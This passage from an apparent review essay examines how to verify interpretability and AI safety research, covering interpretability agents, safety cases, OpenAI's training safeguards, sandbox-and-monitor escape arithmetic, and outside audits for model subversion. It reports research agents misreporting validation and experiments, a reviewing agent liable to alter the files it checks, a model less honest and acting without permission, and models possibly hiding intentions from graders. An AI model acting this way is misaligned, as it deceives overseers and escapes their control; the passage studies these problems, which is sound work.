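Testing still helped. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation stage, accuracy on the overall task fell by 1 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. But a correct answer doesn't show that an agent tested anything. The researchers also ran Claude Code with no prescribed workflow on 31 of the tasks, and it identified the overall task as often as HYVE did. It intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network.

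This matters more for networks that weren't built as test cases. Khan and colleagues also ran HYVE on a ten-component circuit that Meta's Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight components correctly and two partly correctly. Gemini, which had done best at identifying tasks in the small circuits, got one right, two partly right and seven wrong. It often mistook signals that only accompany the answer for causes of it. One circuit is a small sample, but the result suggests that success on artificial circuits is a poor guide to success on real ones.

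### Agents that check research

Agents can produce more research than people can review. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an agent that reviews interpretability projects by running their code. It checks whether the code follows the plan and the results support the conclusions (coherence), and whether another agent gets the same results without seeing the original report (reproducibility). To check generalisability, an agent uses the findings to make predictions about a new model, new data or a related task.

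They tried it on 30 projects, ten of them written by people and the rest by agents. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had a coherence failure. Many of these failures were mundane, such as missing software packages, but some affected the evidence. In one project, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit's scores and the model's, while the replication gave 0.72. The agent had used only some of the examples and hadn't explained how it chose them. Here the choice made the result look worse, but the same omission could easily hide a choice that made a result look better.

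In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the same project, Chenhao Tan gives worse examples. One agent claimed to have validated a circuit, but its code only checked whether each component was on the agent's own list of components. Others reported ablation experiments that didn't appear in their code. Anyone who read only the written reports would have missed these problems.

MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that human reviewers had identified and another 51 that they had missed. It agreed with the reviewers more than 80% of the time, compared with about 45% when it couldn't see or run the code. These figures are promising but not independent, because three of the paper's authors did the reviewing, with only one reviewing each project. The agent ran every evaluation three times and passed an item only if it passed every time. If a single run wrongly fails sound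 work 5% of the time, requiring three independent passes raises that to about 14%. Tan says nobody yet knows how to evaluate an agent like MechEvalAgent.

An agent that reviews research should also not be able to change it. In early trials, Bai and colleagues noticed a risk that MechEvalAgent would modify the source files it was evaluating, so they restricted its access.

Comparing an agent's findings with published work can be an unreliable check because the agent may have memorized the published answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that Claude could list the exact components of the indirect-object circuit, with their roles, without running any experiments. An agent that appears to rediscover this circuit may be reproducing it from its training data. Khan and colleagues therefore left the circuit out of their benchmark.

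### How developers combine the evidence

AI developers can't wait for a single method to settle whether a model is safe, so they increasingly combine different kinds of evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

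Much of the evidence starts as accidental discovery. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff trying out a long-running model saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. This is a sensible way to turn discoveries into tests, but if OpenAI used the same failures to guide both the retraining and the tests, a pass would mostly show that it had fixed those failures. It would need new tasks to show that it had fixed the general problem.

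On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a grading program scores the model's attempts at tasks, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.) OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not the use of the finished model.

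The table sorts some of the proposed safeguards by the kind of evidence they mainly provide.

| Proposed safeguard | Kind of evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| People and agents review training tasks for flaws that a model could exploit | Exploration | Whether they missed any |
| OpenAI runs alignment tests and tracks whether the model recognises them | Testing | How the model acts when it suspects nothing |
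| Versions of the model from partway through training attack the sandbox that contains them | Exploration | Whether a later, more capable version could escape |
| Automated graders can't see the model's written reasoning | Argument | Whether the reasoning reveals the model's intentions anyway |
| Staff record their objections and the remaining risks | Argument | Whether the list is complete |

OpenAI decided at about the same time not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, internal tests found that the model was less honest about its actions than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to push ahead without permission. These results were enough to justify withholding the model, but good results would not have justified a release on their own, since the model might have recognised the tests or failed in ways they didn't cover.

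OpenAI seems to agree that its methods have to be used together. The RBC-Ukraine news report *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* summarises an OpenAI article comparing fixed tests, observation of models in use, and audits by agents that look for misbehaviour. Fixed tests can show whether a new model is worse than the last, but they cover only known risks. Audits find new problems but don't show how often these occur in ordinary use.

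Someone still has to argue that the separate findings together show a system is safe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. Each review considers several layers of protection together. Suppose testing suggests that one escape attempt in 100 would get through the sandbox and that the monitor would miss one in ten. Multiplying these gives one undetected escape in 1,000 attempts, but only if the two failures are independent. A model clever enough to find a gap in the sandbox may also be unusually good at hiding what it is doing, so the true figure could be close to one in 100.

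Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's September proposal would be a large improvement but wouldn't amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries in particular about its tendency to list risks. This is a serious weakness, because a safety case can convincingly address every listed risk and still omit the one that matters. He would also count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stops it, which would give OpenAI more cases to learn from.

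### An attempt to make evidence combine formally

If the argument that joins the evidence is the weak point, writing it as explicit rules would help. *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes doing this with a system called the Composable Assurance Framework. Each piece of evidence becomes a record with six parts: the property, a description, the measure, its value, the supporting evidence and the conditions under which it holds. One example records that an image classifier was 85% accurate under a particular set of attacks. The record includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, so nobody can attach the result to a different version undetected.

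Rules then combine the records. In Zhao's example, a chatbot answers questions from 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate, and its developers add 2,000 that are 80% accurate. A rule records the weighted average, 92%, as the new accuracy. Other rules make one claim depend on another. For example, a performance score counts only if the training run finished properly. If the finished system breaks a limit, the framework blocks its release or, if the system is already in use, restores an earlier version.

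The framework would help keep track of evidence by showing at once which claims need rechecking after a change. But its rules are only as good as the assumptions of whoever writes them, and Zhao doesn't prove that the rules are sound. The 92% is averaged over documents rather than answers, so if half of customers' questions concern the new documents, the relevant average is 87.5%.

Zhao also suggests that a conservative rule could give a group of voting models the robustness score of its weakest member. This isn't always conservative, because the group can do worse than any of its members. Suppose three models each classify six of ten photographs correctly. All three are right on the same four. On each of the other six, one is right and the other two choose the same wrong label, so the group gets only four of the ten right.

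Zhao accepts that the framework works best for evidence that is certain and easy to quantify. For other matters, he proposes signed expert judgements and confidence intervals. These additions would make the record more honest but also bring back the informal judgement the framework was meant to replace.

### Procedures for keeping evidence separate

Several procedures could preserve the distinction between evidence that suggested a claim and evidence that tests it, even when the same people do both.

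Pre-registration means publishing the hypothesis, data, measure and pass mark before running a test. It would have prevented the unexplained choice of examples that MechEvalAgent found, or at least exposed it. HYVE's validation plans do this on a small scale, because the agent commits to a prediction before it sees the result. But the spam example shows that someone can commit in advance to a test that doesn't test the claim, so a second person or agent should review the plan before the test runs.

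Held-out data, the examples that researchers set aside while forming a hypothesis, work well for a single test. If the researchers look at the result, revise the hypothesis and test it again on the same examples, those examples have helped shape the hypothesis. Somani avoided this by writing new prompts after each failure. Even new prompts are a weak test if they follow the same template as the old ones, because they will probably miss the same problems.

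Developers can also assign search and judgement to separate teams. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests and red-teaming do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any subversion would be detectable.

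Stating these claims publicly before the assessment makes it harder to replace them later with easier ones. The claims also need different kinds of evidence. The second is about the outcome of a search, so Apollo can check it directly, but confirming it would show little about tests that weren't tried. The third concerns a finite set of records, so Apollo could in principle check them all, although some attempts may have left no recognisable trace. The fourth is about what would happen in cases that may never have occurred. Apollo could test it only by creating such cases, for example by planting subversive behaviour in a model, as in the auditing game.

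Outside judges depend on the company for access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

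Reviewing a company's finished analysis requires less access. OpenAI accidentally let graders see models' written reasoning during some training, which might have taught the models to hide their intentions. It then published an investigation of the consequences. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. Such a review can catch faulty reasoning, but it is less likely than rerunning the experiments to catch faulty data.

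For proofs, the clearest way to separate discovery from verification is to use an independent checker. A large and possibly unreliable program, or an AI, searches for a proof, and a small program written by other people checks each step. It doesn't matter who found the proof or how many attempts it took. Such a checker would settle doubts like those about the 200 transformer properties that only one verifier in the 2026 competition reported as proved. But it would also have accepted the shop's empty theorem about addresses, so people still have to review what the theorem states.

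### What strict separation costs

Some of these procedures assume that researchers already know what to test, but in a young science they often don't. Nobody has settled which kind of ablation to use or how faithful a circuit should be, and Tan notes that even human reviewers disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise. A researcher who commits to a measure too early may spend months testing something that does not matter. Counterexample-guided loops also work because people can change their hypothesis as soon as it fails.

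Verification also takes time. Bai and colleagues' reviewers took an average of 2.2 hours per project, which is reasonable for one paper but a lot for the output of many agents. Apollo's assessment will take four months, whereas OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after GPT-6 Astra. If companies keep replacing models at that pace, a careful test may finish after the model is no longer in use. OpenAI also says its experience with the long-running model reinforced the value of gradual deployment, since people found the failures by using the model.

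These are good reasons not to require pre-registration for every experiment, but they don't justify presenting an exploratory result as confirmed. A researcher can easily report how many hypotheses they tried if an agent keeps a log. How strict a test should be depends on what people will do with the result. If a guess about a circuit only decides which experiment to run next, a wrong guess wastes a few days. If a company will resume training or release a model because of a claim, it can spare the time to have someone else choose the test and run it on data that wasn't used to form the claim.
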